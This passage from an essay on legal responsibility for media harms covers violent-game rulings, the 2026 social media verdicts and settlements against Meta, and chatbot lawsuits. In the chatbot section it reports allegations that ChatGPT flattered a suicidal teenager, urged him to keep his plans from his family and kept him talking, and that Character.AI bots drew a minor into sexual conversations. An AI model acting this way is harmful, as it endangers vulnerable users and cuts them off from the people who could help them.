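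California offered psychological research as evidence of harm, but the Court held that the studies did not prove that violent games cause minors to act aggressively. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2011), Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that nearly all of the research showed only correlation and had "significant, admitted flaws in methodology". He added that any effects were small and no different from those of other media, such as Saturday morning cartoons, which California had not restricted. The Court also rejected the argument that games are a special case because the player takes part in the violence.

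In Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association, the Supreme Court decided only that California had not proved enough to restrict speech, though the ruling is sometimes taken as a finding that games are harmless. Justice Stephen Breyer accepted much the same evidence in his dissent, because he thought judges should defer more to legislators on such questions. Calvert, Bunker and Bissell, who study communication and law, suggest that the majority may have demanded too much of social science. The dispute was largely about who should bear the risk of being wrong while the evidence is uncertain.

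California also argued that the law helped parents. The Court answered that the industry's voluntary ratings already largely did this, and that the ban would also affect children whose parents did not mind the games. Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, thought that the Constitution gives nobody a right to speak to children without going through their parents. Scalia replied that the state might enforce a ban that a parent had asked for, but that laws like the one Thomas defended impose "governmental authority, subject only to a parental veto". Both justices assumed that parents should decide, but they disagreed about what the law should do when a parent has said nothing, as is usual when a parent does not know about a game.

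Breyer doubted that the ratings worked as well as the majority believed. He cited a Federal Trade Commission test in which about a fifth of the under-17s who tried to buy a Mature game succeeded. After *Brown*, a shop that sells such a game to a child generally breaks only its own policy or the industry's. The maker has usually done its part once the rating is on the box, and parents are then responsible for reading the rating and enforcing it at home.

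### When people mention games

People blame video games for some shootings more than others. In *He does not look like video games made him do it* (2019), Markey, Ivory and colleagues tested whether the shooter's race makes a difference. They reasoned that a stereotype links racial minorities with violent crime, so people may look for an outside cause when a white teenager kills.

In one experiment, 169 people read an invented news story about an 18-year-old school shooter who was a video game enthusiast. Some read about a white shooter and the others about a black one. Those who read about the white shooter were more likely to blame games. The Week's *People are more likely to blame video games for mass shootings* reported that the participants were students and that 88 per cent of them were white, so the result may not hold for Americans in general.

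Markey and colleagues then searched 204,796 news stories about 204 mass shootings in the United States for mentions of video games. When the shooting was at a school, stories were about eight times as likely to mention games if the shooter was white than if he was black. This figure is less precise than the number of stories suggests, because many stories covered the same shooter and relatively few of the 204 shootings took place at schools. White school shooters may also have played more games, or reporters may have known more about their hobbies. Neither possibility can explain the experiment's result, because both versions described the same enthusiast. Together, the two studies give fairly good evidence of a racial difference in whose violence is blamed on video games, but the figure of eight is less certain.

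The finding complicates the objection that AI is only the latest scapegoat after comic books and video games, because blaming an outside influence can also excuse the person who acted. If reporters look for such an influence on a white teenager but not on a black one, they treat the black teenager as more to blame for a similar act. Markey warned that this could lead to unfair treatment in the justice system, according to SciTechDaily.

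### Where the research stands

Researchers still disagree about whether violent video games are linked to aggression, but much less about whether they are linked to killing. A task force of the American Psychological Association (APA) found a link between violent games and some kinds of aggression, but too little research to draw conclusions about lethal violence.

Those who see a real effect can cite experiments. In one by the psychologist Brad Bushman and a colleague, children aged 8 to 12 played or watched versions of *Minecraft* and then came across a disabled handgun in another room. About 62 per cent of those who saw the version with guns touched the real one, compared with 44 per cent of those who saw the non-violent version. Joe Hilgard, who studies games and aggression, told Good Morning America that he thought the data showed a weaker relationship than the study indicated.

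Researchers on both sides of the debate over violent games have found similarly small links with aggression. Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018) combined 24 studies that followed young people over time, and found that those who played violent games later became slightly more physically aggressive. The standardised effect was about 0.08 after allowing for other influences. Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020) combined 28 such studies and found a correlation of about 0.06, which means that game play could account for less than half of one per cent of the differences in aggression (the correlation squared). Prescott's team considers the effect real, while Drummond's considers it too small to matter and possibly a product of weak methods.

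These studies mostly measure things like fighting at school. School shootings are so rare that a study of a few thousand teenagers could not show whether games make them more likely. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why We Need to Return to the Question of the Effects* argues that people have therefore been wrong to treat the matter as settled. The centre is more concerned about other players than about the content developers create. In a survey it commissioned, 51 per cent of multiplayer players said they had come across extremist statements in the games.

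### Addiction and Uvalde

Since 2023, families have sued the makers of games such as *Fortnite* and *Roblox* over addiction, alleging that the companies designed rewards and in-game purchases to keep children playing compulsively. These suits avoid two of the problems that defeated the Paducah families. The player is the person harmed, so the injury doesn't depend on a killer's decision, and the families object more to how the game holds a child's attention than to what it depicts. Their claims are closer to the features Boggs left open, although a maker can answer that a game's rewards are part of its expression. In June 2024, a federal panel declined to gather the early cases before one judge, so the families in federal court had to pursue them separately.

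The families of children killed in Uvalde, Texas, combined the older kind of claim with the newer one. In May 2022, an 18-year-old killed 19 children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School with a rifle made by Daniel Defense. Two years later, families sued the gunmaker and, in a separate suit, Activision, the maker of *Call of Duty*, and Meta, the owner of Instagram. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that they accused the companies of marketing the weapons to him before he was 18. They alleged that Activision's game had taught him to covet the rifle and that its "addictive dopamine reward system" worked on the highly malleable brains of adolescent boys.

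Activision's lawyer argued at a hearing that the First Amendment protects the game's contents (Dalton, 2025). Judge William Highberger refused to dismiss the company on that ground, but in January 2026 he dismissed Activision from the case because the families had failed to allege "legally cognizable causation and duty", according to MyNewsLA. He had already dismissed Meta, to avoid "limitless liability" for violence by other people anywhere in the world. The families have appealed the Meta decision.

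Highberger did not clear the companies morally. According to MyNewsLA, he wrote that he had assumed the worst about their behaviour and that the families' lawyers had shown Meta to be "opportunistic and quite probably cynical". He told the families to take their policy arguments to the appeal courts, which could change the law. Boggs had sent families to the legislature 23 years earlier, and the Supreme Court later struck down a law that a legislature passed.

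Public authorities have also fared well in court. Teachers and students who survived the attack sued the state police and Uvalde County over the botched response, but in June 2026 the Texas Supreme Court let the dismissal of their suit stand (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

### Novels, games and chatbots

Whether chatbot companies should expect the same protection depends on how far a chatbot resembles a game. Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026), in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, compare both with novels. Their title refers to Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), whose hero dies by suicide and which people linked to deaths among its young readers. They argue that a person who talks to a chatbot is usually playing a game of make-believe, as a reader of fiction does, and can be deeply moved while knowing that the character is not real. The three media differ in what the maker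 can do and see:

| | Novel | Video game | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who shapes the content | The author | The maker, with some choices left to the player | The user and the chatbot together, within limits the company sets |
| Control after release | Almost none | Updates, new rules | Updates at any time; intervention during a conversation |
| What the maker can observe | Almost nothing about a reader | Patterns among players of online games | Individual conversations |
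| Where it stops | The end of a chapter or the book | Usually at a level or mission | No natural stopping point |

The first row seems to favour chatbot companies, since they have the least control over the exact words. Voinea and colleagues reply that responsibility depends on whether a reasonably prudent maker could have foreseen a harm and taken steps to prevent it. Goethe could not see a reader in distress or change the copy in that reader's hands. Riot Games, which makes *League of Legends*, used data on players' behaviour to detect abuse and respond to it. A chatbot company can detect a dangerous pattern and change the product for everyone, as Replika did after its companion chatbots sexually harassed users.

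Voinea and colleagues also object to features that make it easier to forget that the character is fictional. A chatbot may remember past conversations, flatter the user and say it missed them, in an interface that looks like texting a friend. They call this "leaky" fiction and attribute it to companies' wish to keep people talking. A company that designs a chatbot this way has a weaker excuse when a vulnerable user takes the character seriously.

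The older video game rulings may not carry over to chatbots. Boggs noted that in every case he had found where a defendant was liable for giving someone the means to commit a crime, the defendant knew of that particular person's dangerous tendency. The makers of *Doom* did not know that Carneal existed, whereas a chatbot company may have a record of a user's suicidal messages, and its own software may have flagged them.

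Voinea and colleagues require only that a company can foresee a general kind of harm, such as some users becoming dangerously attached. Babcock held that knowing some disturbed people might react badly does not create a legal duty. The two positions are compatible because Voinea and colleagues are writing about moral responsibility. A company that knew only the general risk could be morally to blame on their account and still have no legal duty under Babcock's.

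The comparison with fiction also fits some chatbots better than others. It suits a Character.AI user who talks to a character from a television series, but the fifteen-year-old who asks for a diet wants advice and may well believe what she reads. Her case is closer to consulting a nutritionist, whom people expect to be right.

The line between games and chatbots is also less clear than the table suggests. A game sold on a cartridge in 1997 was almost as fixed as a novel, but the maker of an online game today can monitor its players and change the rules after release. If responsibility depends on knowledge and control, some game makers may now bear more of it than the makers of *Doom* did.

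Voinea and colleagues accept that no company can prevent every harm, but say that a company may have to withdraw its chatbot if grave harms keep recurring despite serious efforts to stop them. The judges in *Watters* took the prospect of withdrawing a game as a sign that the mother was asking too much. That game was sold in a box, and its maker could only choose whether to sell it. A company that can interrupt a single conversation cannot rely on that argument as heavily.

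## Social media as an earlier case

Social media companies have about as much control over their products as chatbot companies do. They can see what each user looks at and can change an app overnight. However, other people make most of the posts and videos, and for almost thirty years Section 230 shielded the companies from lawsuits over that content. But in March 2026, juries in two states found against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and in August Meta agreed to settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every state.

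### From posts to design

Suppose a thirteen-year-old spends her nights watching videos about extreme dieting. A suit over the videos themselves would probably fail, but her parents' lawyers can object instead to the endless feed, the autoplay that starts another video before she chooses one, and the notifications that bring her back to the app. The company built those features itself, so the lawyers can argue that Section 230 does not cover them.

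Lawyers for young users took this approach in Los Angeles, where they compared Instagram and YouTube to a "digital casino", according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). New Mexico did the same when it sued Meta over the sexual exploitation of children and other harms. The state's case briefing, *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), attributes the harms to "design choices and deceptive statements, not user content". Judge Boggs had left open the possibility of such claims in the Paducah case.

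Design and content are hard to separate in practice. The harm an endless feed does depends partly on what is in it, because dull videos would not keep users awake. A company can also argue that choosing which post to show next is editing, which the First Amendment protects. A beauty filter is an easier case because it is the company's own tool and alters a picture the user took of herself. Even some of Meta's critics were uneasy about where the verdicts might lead. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta "a terrible company" but warns readers to understand what they are cheering for.

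When a family complains about autoplay rather than a particular video, attention also shifts to the company's staff from the more obvious people to blame, such as the video's maker and a parent who let the child watch. Lawyers then ask what the staff knew and intended, and much of the evidence is in the company's files.

### What the internal documents added

In 2021, the Wall Street Journal published a series of articles based on documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee. According to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026), the newspaper found that the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers' mental health and body image, especially girls'. State attorneys general investigated, and 29 states sued Meta in 2023. The lawsuits forced Meta to hand over many more documents than Haugen had leaked.

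In the New Mexico case, Judge Bryan Biedscheid cited several internal Meta documents in the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). A presentation from May 2020 described approval and acceptance as "huge rewards for teens" and included a graphic with arrows running from fewer notifications to fewer sessions to less time spent. In August 2022, Meta's staff reported that 18.3 per cent of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week behaved in ways associated with problematic use, and that 7.4 per cent used it at hours that probably reduced their sleep. An internal document from 2019 reported that teenagers made up 26 per cent of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who befriend children to abuse them.

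Such documents helped show that the harm was foreseeable, which the Paducah families had failed to do. Meta could hardly say it had no reason to expect teenagers to lose sleep, since it had measured the problem. Under the Path Model, evidence that a company knew about a harm and carried on also leads people to judge its conduct as deliberate, so its reasons affect how much they blame it. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, told the jury in the states' case that the company makes no money from people who step away from the product, a reason that does little to justify its conduct.

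The documents are weaker evidence of causation. They show what employees measured and believed, but a teenager who uses Instagram compulsively may have been unhappy before the compulsive use began. Proving that the app made a particular person ill requires other evidence, which a jury in Los Angeles heard over five weeks.

### The K.G.M. trial

The plaintiff, whom the court identified as K.G.M. and her lawyers called Kaley, was a 20-year-old woman from Chico, California. She had sued Meta, Google's YouTube, TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat. Her case was a bellwether for about 2,000 other pending lawsuits, meaning a test case that helps both sides estimate what similar claims are worth. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial for undisclosed sums.

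Kaley testified that she began using YouTube at six and was on social media "all day long" as a child. She started on Instagram at nine, according to *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026), or at eleven, according to Michigan Public, both below Meta's minimum age of 13. At school she would run to the bathroom to check how many likes her posts had. She withdrew from friends and family, compared herself with other people, and developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in her appearance.

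Her lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed the jury a 35-foot collage of selfies she had posted, many of them altered with beauty filters, and internal documents from Meta. In one, the writer reasoned that to win with teenagers "we must bring them in as tweens". According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that safety had always been a priority and asked why people would keep using a product if they were not having a good experience. His answer depends on users being able to stop easily, which people who claim addiction deny.

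Meta's defence focused mainly on Kaley's home, where its lawyers emphasised that her medical records indicated emotional and physical abuse. Yuan (2026), in *Meta, YouTube must pay $6m in Calif. damages over youth's mental health*, lists the other causes the two companies put forward: divorce and verbal abuse in the family, conflicts with relatives, difficulties at school and trouble with peers. Meta's lawyers also said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. After the verdict, Meta made a milder version of the argument to reporters, saying that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". It repeated that statement to them in July.

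YouTube relied less on arguments about her family. It argued that its video service is more like television than social media, and that she had watched its endlessly scrolling short videos for only about a minute a day on average.

A company can blame a family for failing to supervise a child, or for making the child ill. A company that blames poor supervision more or less accepts that its product can be dangerous. Meta instead argued that abuse had made the child ill. This was a serious argument, because abuse at home can certainly cause depression, but it doesn't rule out Instagram as another cause. A child who is miserable at home may spend more time on her phone and be more harmed by what happens there. Tort law generally holds a careless party liable even when the victim was unusually fragile.

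Under the legal test, Kaley had to prove that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, but not that social media was the only or main cause of her illness. A juror could therefore believe most of what Meta said about her home and still vote against the company. Judge Carolyn Kuhl told the jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos Kaley had seen.

The jury deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days and reached its verdict on 25 March 2026. It found that both companies had been negligent in the design or operation of their apps, and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming Kaley. It also found that they knew or should have known the apps were dangerous to minors and had failed to warn of the danger. A further finding of malice, oppression or fraud made punitive damages possible. Ten of the twelve jurors consistently sided with Kaley,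 one more than the nine that each finding required.

| | Meta (70 per cent) | YouTube (30 per cent) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Punitive damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Total | $4.2 million | $1.8 million | $6 million |

Meta's and YouTube's shares of the blame add up to 100 per cent, which leaves nothing for Kaley's family or for the two companies that settled. In the Tesla case, the driver had also settled, but the jury still gave him 67 per cent. The Los Angeles split compares Meta with YouTube and does not measure how heavily the jurors weighed Kaley's home life.

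The Spokesman-Review's *Instagram, YouTube found liable in lawsuit* reported that a few days before the verdict, the jurors asked the judge whether all of them should help decide the damages or only those who had agreed. Their disagreement was evidently serious enough that they were unsure whether the two dissenters still had a say.

On 9 June, Kuhl refused Meta and Google's request to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, rejecting their arguments under Section 230 (Insurance Journal, *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026) and the First Amendment. According to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, she found "substantial evidence" that the companies had caused Kaley's harms, including her addiction. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to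 blame*, 2026), and YouTube filed one six days later. If the appeal court decides that features such as infinite scroll can't be separated from the posts they deliver, Kaley could lose without any finding that the jury was wrong about her illness.

### The other cases of 2026

One jury decided Kaley's case, and the Los Angeles test cases that followed ended without another verdict, so her case is not enough to conclude that juries no longer accept attempts to blame a family.

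| Case | What happened |
|---|---|
| New Mexico v. Meta, jury phase | $375 million penalty, 24 March |
| K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube | $6 million verdict, 25 March |
| Boy of 15 from Florida | Settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap; dropped his claims against Meta, July |
| New Mexico v. Meta, judge's phase | $567 million and new safety measures, 6 August |
| State attorneys general v. Meta | Settled during trial, 26 August |
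| S.J. (16) and K.D.B. (18) | Settled with all four companies, the last of them after jury selection had begun |
| First school district chosen for trial | Settled with all the companies |

Meta came closest to a win in the case of the boy from Florida, who withdrew five days before his trial was due to start and received no money from Meta. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* that the boy's lawyers cited the success of the wider litigation and his worries about enduring a gruelling trial of several weeks.

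His second reason suggests that blaming a family could help a company even if it persuades no jury. Kaley had to sit in court while lawyers for two of the world's largest companies went through records of abuse in her home. Another teenager, or a parent, might settle for less or give up to avoid that. Nothing shows that the boy from Florida did so for this reason. But the terms of most of the settlements are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether a company was afraid of losing or a family was afraid of being examined. A second jury could have considered evidence about a plaintiff's family in the trial of S.J.'s and K.D.B.'s claims. Meta settled with K.D.B. two days after jury selection began, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026), and Snap had settled by the following Monday (Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026)).

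The plaintiff in New Mexico was the state, so its victory over Meta was not a second test of the family argument. The jury had to decide whether Meta had misled the public, and then how many people under 18 had used its platforms because nobody had properly informed them of the risks. It did not have to establish what had made one teenager ill or what her parents were like. It counted 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The jurors took less than a day, according to Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*, while those in Los Angeles took nine days.

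In the second phase, Biedscheid decided alone whether Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal category for harms to a whole community. He compared Meta's platforms to factories, and children's psychological harm to the pollution from factories. By that comparison, the harm is a by-product that the company should pay to clean up, whatever else may have hurt the children. Biedscheid ordered warnings, restrictions on Meta's AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month, about three hours a day, for users under 18 in New Mexico.

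Parts of the order may be difficult to carry out. Meta must ask for proof of age from users it believes are under 13, but a federal privacy law restricts collecting data from children that young, as Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, point out. The order also set no deadline for Meta to introduce the measures, and the company said it would appeal. (In October, another New Mexico ruling ordered Meta to pay a much larger penalty, $25 billion, but that case was about misleading users over privacy and hate speech.)

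### The settlement with the states

The states' federal case against Meta went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August. Meta and the states announced a settlement eight days later, when the head of Instagram was partway through his testimony. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* reports that the main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories and is worth up to $17.1 billion. Texas made its own agreement for more than $1 billion, which brings the total to about $18 billion. Florida and New Mexico joined neither agreement.

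Meta (2026) and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) both list the settlement's terms. Some terms change what the company does, some give parents a setting to control, and others limit what teenagers can do. The table sorts them by whom they mainly affect.

| Mainly affects | Subject | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Filters | No cosmetic-surgery or extreme-makeup filters for under-18s |
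| Meta | Likes | Under-18s do not see the number of likes, at least by default |
| Meta | Reports of harmful content | A response to 90 per cent of teenagers' reports within six hours |
| Meta | Existing protections | Keep and improve limits on adult content and contact from strangers |
| Meta | Age assurance | Better detection of under-13s and of teenagers posing as adults |
| Meta | Oversight | Yearly audits for five years; data for an independent research foundation; no misleading claims about safety |
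| Parents | Supervision | Alerts about second accounts and suspicious contacts; regular reports on use |
| Parents | Feed and autoplay | Teenagers may choose an unpersonalised feed and turn autoplay off; parents may require either |
| Teenagers, unless a parent agrees otherwise | Daily limit | Two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram |
| Teenagers, unless a parent agrees otherwise | Night block | No access from midnight to 6 a.m. |
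| Teenagers | Notifications | Muted by default during school hours and overnight |
| Teenagers | Interruptions | Prompts after 15 minutes without a break, and at 60 and 90 minutes in a day |

Private messages are exempt from the daily limit, the night block and the school-hours restrictions. Meta calls the interruptions "prompts", while the Wisconsin Department of Justice calls them "mandatory pauses". Their effect depends largely on how Meta builds them, because a prompt that a teenager can dismiss with a tap is much weaker than a pause.

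The terms place meaningful obligations on Meta itself. It can no longer offer a fourteen-year-old girl an image of how she would look after cosmetic surgery, and parents don't have to do anything to prevent it. Its age-detection system must match the leading commercial one and pass a yearly test by an outside body, according to the Daily Journal. Courts can enforce these terms, unlike Meta's earlier voluntary promises.

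But the settlement leaves in place the feature at the centre of the lawsuits, a personalised feed built to hold attention. A two-hour limit reduces the time a teenager spends on the feed but doesn't make it less absorbing. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, objects in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that Meta may still use behavioural data to keep people on the app, and that teenagers get the alternative feed only if they or their parents ask for it. EPIC also argues that much of the agreement repeats what Meta already claimed to do.

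Parents must also now decide whether to keep the daily limit and the night block. If a father lifts the limit and his daughter later becomes ill, a company can point out that he switched off a protection, much as the maker of a Mature game can point to the rating on the box. The settlement does not assign him fault. Meta admits no wrongdoing in it, and it gives families no right to sue if Meta breaks its terms. Individuals and schools can still bring their own cases about the apps.

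### The share that depends on rivals

Meta guaranteed about $12.7 billion of the $18 billion, to be paid over ten years. That is roughly $1.3 billion a year, or 0.6 per cent of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The agreement lists services such as a suicide and crisis line as possible uses of the money but does not require states to fund them, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*.

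The other $5.3 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok introducing a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age assurance, and also paying money of their own. Meta says each company would have to match the 30 per cent figure, while Ortutay and Chan describe a single matching sum split between the two. If rivals accept similar terms, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour per app, its night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and both last ten years instead of five.

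Meta justifies the condition by saying that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. This is plausible, and a rule that covered every app would probably do more good. But Meta also benefits whatever its rivals decide. If they refuse, Meta keeps $5.3 billion and the looser limits, and if they accept, its rivals also lose teenagers' time.

Meta also wants the law to make app stores verify users' ages and get a parent's approval before a teenager downloads an app. One check at the store could save families from proving a child's age to dozens of companies. It would also move part of the job from Meta to Apple and Google, which run the main stores, and to the parent who approves the download, adding all of them to the parties people could blame after a harm.

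*Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, lists further criticisms. One is that the settlement is "regulatory capture via litigation", meaning that a dominant company has helped write the rules for its industry. Another is that some of the changes would violate the First Amendment if a legislature imposed them. The Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent games to minors, and a law that blocked teenagers from Instagram at midnight would face a similar challenge. Because Meta agreed to the block, the states did not have to answer that challenge, but a company that has not settled could still raise it.

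### The dispute over mental health

In his judgment, Biedscheid called problematic social media use "a cause" of the youth mental health crisis in New Mexico, not the only one. He relied partly on a 2023 advisory in which the US Surgeon General warned that features such as autoplay and infinite scroll can encourage excessive use. State surveys showed that persistent sadness or hopelessness among high-school students was 16 per cent higher in 2023 than in 2013, and other data showed that major depressive episodes among the state's young people more than doubled over about the same period.

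Those figures show that teenagers are worse off, but they don't show why. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, noted in a report on social media that people have also blamed gun violence, climate change, parental attitudes, poverty and isolation. The report concluded that existing research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population.

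An effect can be small on average but severe for some people. If Instagram makes no difference to most teenagers, helps some and seriously harms a few in every hundred, a study of averages may find almost no effect. Meta estimated that 18.3 per cent of its teenage users showed signs of problematic use, so the affected group could be large, although many of them may not be ill. Researchers who doubt an effect on the population and a jury that found an effect in Kaley's case could both be right.

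### The comparison with tobacco

Lawyers and journalists often compare these cases with the lawsuits against cigarette makers in the 1990s. They usually say that tobacco companies escaped blame for decades by appealing to smokers' "personal responsibility", and that social media companies are now shifting responsibility to families in the same way.

In *Tobacco Industry Use of Personal Responsibility Rhetoric in Public Relations and Litigation*, Friedman, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) found that tobacco companies rarely used the phrase "personal responsibility" and preferred "freedom of choice". The companies used this to mean a right to smoke in their public relations, and in court to mean that people who chose to smoke were solely to blame for their injuries. The argument could be very effective. In 1988, a federal jury in New Jersey found Rose Cipollone, who had died of lung cancer, 80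 per cent responsible for her illness. This barred her family from recovering damages for the cigarette maker's failure to warn her. The jury awarded her husband $400,000 on a different claim, but an appeals court overturned the award.

Meta's main defence in Los Angeles was that something other than Instagram had made Kaley ill. It is difficult to tell a jury that a nine-year-old freely chose the app's risks. Meta's argument is closer to the tobacco companies' older strategy of casting doubt on whether smoking caused disease. However, scientists had strong evidence by the 1950s that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas they still disagree about the effects of social media. A company may fairly dispute a cause that researchers also dispute, so the resemblance does not prove bad faith.

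The language of choice is easier to find in Meta's announcement of the settlement, where the company repeatedly speaks of "empowering" parents. The parent replaces the adult smoker as the person who decides. So far this matches only the public use of such language that Friedman and colleagues described. It would match the courtroom use if Meta later argued that a parent who had lifted a time limit was to blame for what followed.

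The comparison with tobacco fits the states' lawsuits better than it fits the rhetoric. In the 1990s, states sued cigarette makers for the cost of treating sick smokers. Because the plaintiffs were states and not smokers, the companies could not blame them for their own injury. In 1998, 46 states settled for about $206 billion over 25 years. The attorneys general who sued Meta had the same advantage, because there was no plaintiff's home life for its lawyers to investigate. The remedies differ in that parents can lift the daily limit and night block in Meta's agreement, but could not lift for their own children the tobacco agreement's bans on cartoon characters and most billboards in cigarette advertising.

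## What families and companies say in the chatbot lawsuits

Meta told a Los Angeles jury that abuse at home had made Kaley ill. Chatbot companies have made similar arguments about users who died, but their position is harder than Meta's because their own software generated the messages in dispute. Families, injured users and several governments have sued them since October 2024. No jury has decided any of the cases below, so most of what either side says is still an allegation.

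### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had spent months talking to a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia accused the company of marketing a "dangerous and untested" product without proper safeguards. She alleged that its characters drew him into romantic and sexual conversations, and that the romance continued after he expressed suicidal thoughts.

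Setzer's parents noticed that he was withdrawing, sent him to a therapist and took his phone away, without knowing that a chatbot was involved. This makes it hard to call them careless, although a defence lawyer could use his treatment records as evidence of another cause.

Character.AI first argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers a conversation with a chatbot, as it covers a player's interaction with a video game character. This defence was not about the family, and if the court had accepted it, the court would never have considered who caused the death.

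Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead in May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* slightly overstates her ruling when it reports that she rejected the free-speech argument. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, so the company could have raised the point again later. On product liability, she made much the same distinction as Boggs had in the Paducah case. She treated the app as a product where Garcia objected to its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where she objected to ideas expressed in the conversations.

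Garcia also sued Google and Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. They had worked on chatbots at Google before starting the company, and in 2024 Google rehired them and paid to license Character.AI's technology. Google replied that the two companies were entirely separate and that it had not designed or managed the app. But Conway allowed Garcia to argue that Google had supplied a component of the product and had knowingly helped Character.AI do wrong.

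In January 2026, lawyers disclosed in court filings that Character.AI, its founders and Google had agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The terms are secret. Because of the settlements, no jury compared Character.AI's share of the blame with Google's. Other courts can consider Conway's ruling but do not have to follow it.

### The Raines' account

Matthew and Maria Raine, who sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam, make much more detailed allegations about decisions inside the company. In the *First Amended Complaint*, their lawyers at Edelson PC bring seven claims, including defective design and failure to warn. The defendants are three OpenAI companies, Sam Altman, and up to ten employees and ten investors whom the lawyers cannot yet name. The lawyers accuse the employees of cutting short safety testing of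 GPT-4o, the model Adam used, and the investors of pressing for its early release.

Raine began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry and chemistry homework. By late autumn he was writing to it about anxiety, loneliness and the deaths of his dog and his grandmother. The lawyers argue that the chatbot then took his family's place. When he wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had met only "the version of you you let him see". When he wrote that he wanted someone at home to discover his plans and stop him, it allegedly urged him to keep them hidden. If a jury accepts that ChatGPT helped conceal the danger from his parents, it will be harder to blame them for missing it.

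The lawyers attribute such replies to design choices that made GPT-4o remember personal details, imitate human empathy, flatter the user and encourage further conversation. They also point to two changes in OpenAI's written instructions for its models. At first, ChatGPT refused questions about self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI told the model to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to "change or quit the conversation". On 12 February 2025, it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations". According to the lawyers, Raine went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and his messages with self-harm language increased tenfold.

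The timing fits the family's account, but it would also fit if the boy's condition was getting worse for other reasons and he wrote more as it did. The 2024 instruction is not obviously reckless, because a person in crisis may be worse off if the conversation ends, and the lawyers acknowledge that OpenAI also told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm. Their better argument is that OpenAI gave the model the difficult task of continuing to talk about self-harm without reinforcing it, and released the model without enough testing to know whether it could do this.

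The family's lawyers used the two changes to make a more serious accusation. In a *News Alert* (2025), they told journalists that they now allege intentional misconduct in the amended complaint, rather than reckless indifference. According to the Path Model, someone who believes this will ask for the company's reasons. The Raines claim that Altman brought the launch forward to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). They add that OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion in under a year.

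The lawyers also counted 213 mentions of suicide by Raine and 1,275 by ChatGPT, Tech Policy Press reported. OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50 per cent confidence and 23 with more than 90 per cent.

The comparison between 213 and 1,275 is weaker evidence than it looks. A reply that tells someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide, so the larger number may include many of the referrals that OpenAI cites in its defence. The flags are better evidence because they indicate that the company's software had detected a danger while there was still time to act.

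Miers asked what critics want chatbot companies to do when a user indicates suicidal intent. The Raines want OpenAI to verify ages, require parental consent, give parents controls over a child's account, and end a conversation automatically if it turns to methods of self-harm.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It denied that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death and put forward several other explanations, which direct blame to different places:

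| OpenAI's argument | Where it directs blame |
|---|---|
| Raine broke rules against discussing self-harm and getting around safeguards | Raine |
| A user under 18 needs a parent's permission | Raine and, indirectly, his parents |
| He told ChatGPT that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help | People around him |
| He had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT | His illness |
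| He got information from another AI service and a website | Other companies |
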